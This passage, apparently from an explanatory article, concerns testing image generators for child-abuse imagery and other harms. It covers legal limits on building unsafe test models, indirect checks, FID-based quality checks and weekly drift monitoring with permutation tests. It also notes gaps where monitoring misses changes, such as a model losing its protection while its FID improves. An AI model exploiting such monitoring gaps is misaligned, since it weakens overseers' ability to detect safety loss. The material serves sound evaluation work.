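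The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt or possess a tool for creating such images. Importance sampling depends on a deliberately unsafe version of the model, so building one to test for child abuse images could be a crime regardless of what it produced. A separate EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material is due to apply from 2 December 2026.

Evaluators without authorisation must rely on indirect evidence. They can measure how often a filter rejects a prompt before the model generates an image. Part of Alibaba's InGuard system works at this stage, by classifying the prompt's embedding. They can also search the training data for fingerprints of known abuse images, as Thiel did with LAION-5B, or test whether a model generates both sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children, which would suggest that it could combine the two. These checks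 may reveal a danger, but none gives a harm rate, and with no samples the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on that rate is 100 per cent.

### What similarity scores can add

Harm counts need a check on quality, as the garbled pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 show. A similarity score can provide part of that check, but only if the evaluator computes it on the right prompts. A good FID on COCO captions wouldn't have revealed that the model couldn't interpret forum slang or Chinese. The best comparison uses harmless versions of the prompts in the harm test, like the reworded sentences of Leng and colleagues. The evaluator should also check that the pictures match their prompts, which FID doesn't measure.

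An evaluator can also use similarity scores to detect whether a model has changed since its last harm test. On the day of the test, the evaluator saves the model's outputs for a fixed list of prompts as the reference set. Each week, the evaluator runs the same prompts with the same settings and compares the new outputs with the saved ones. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator repeats the harm test. The list has to stay fixed because otherwise a change in what people request would look like a change in the model.

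A permutation test, like the one in ZID, lets the evaluator set the rate of false alarms. A weekly comparison would give two or three false alarms a year at the 5 per cent level, and about one every two years at the 1 per cent level. With FID, the evaluator can compare a shift in the score with the variation between repeated samples. For the guided generator in *The FID Lottery*, a shift of 0.1 would be noticeably larger than that variation.

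An alarm based on FID must respond when the score improves as well as when it worsens, because a model can lose its protection while its FID improves. This happened in the retraining test by Alam and colleagues.

A developer can detect any change to the model more reliably than with a similarity score by comparing its files with saved copies. An outsider who can fix the random numbers behind each picture can compare old and new pictures one by one, which is more sensitive than comparing two sets. The similarity score is most useful to an outsider who sees only random outputs. Even then, it will mostly detect broad changes, since a small share of harmful outputs barely changes it. If an update affects only prompts that aren't on the list, the score will miss it, even though the old harm rate no longer applies.
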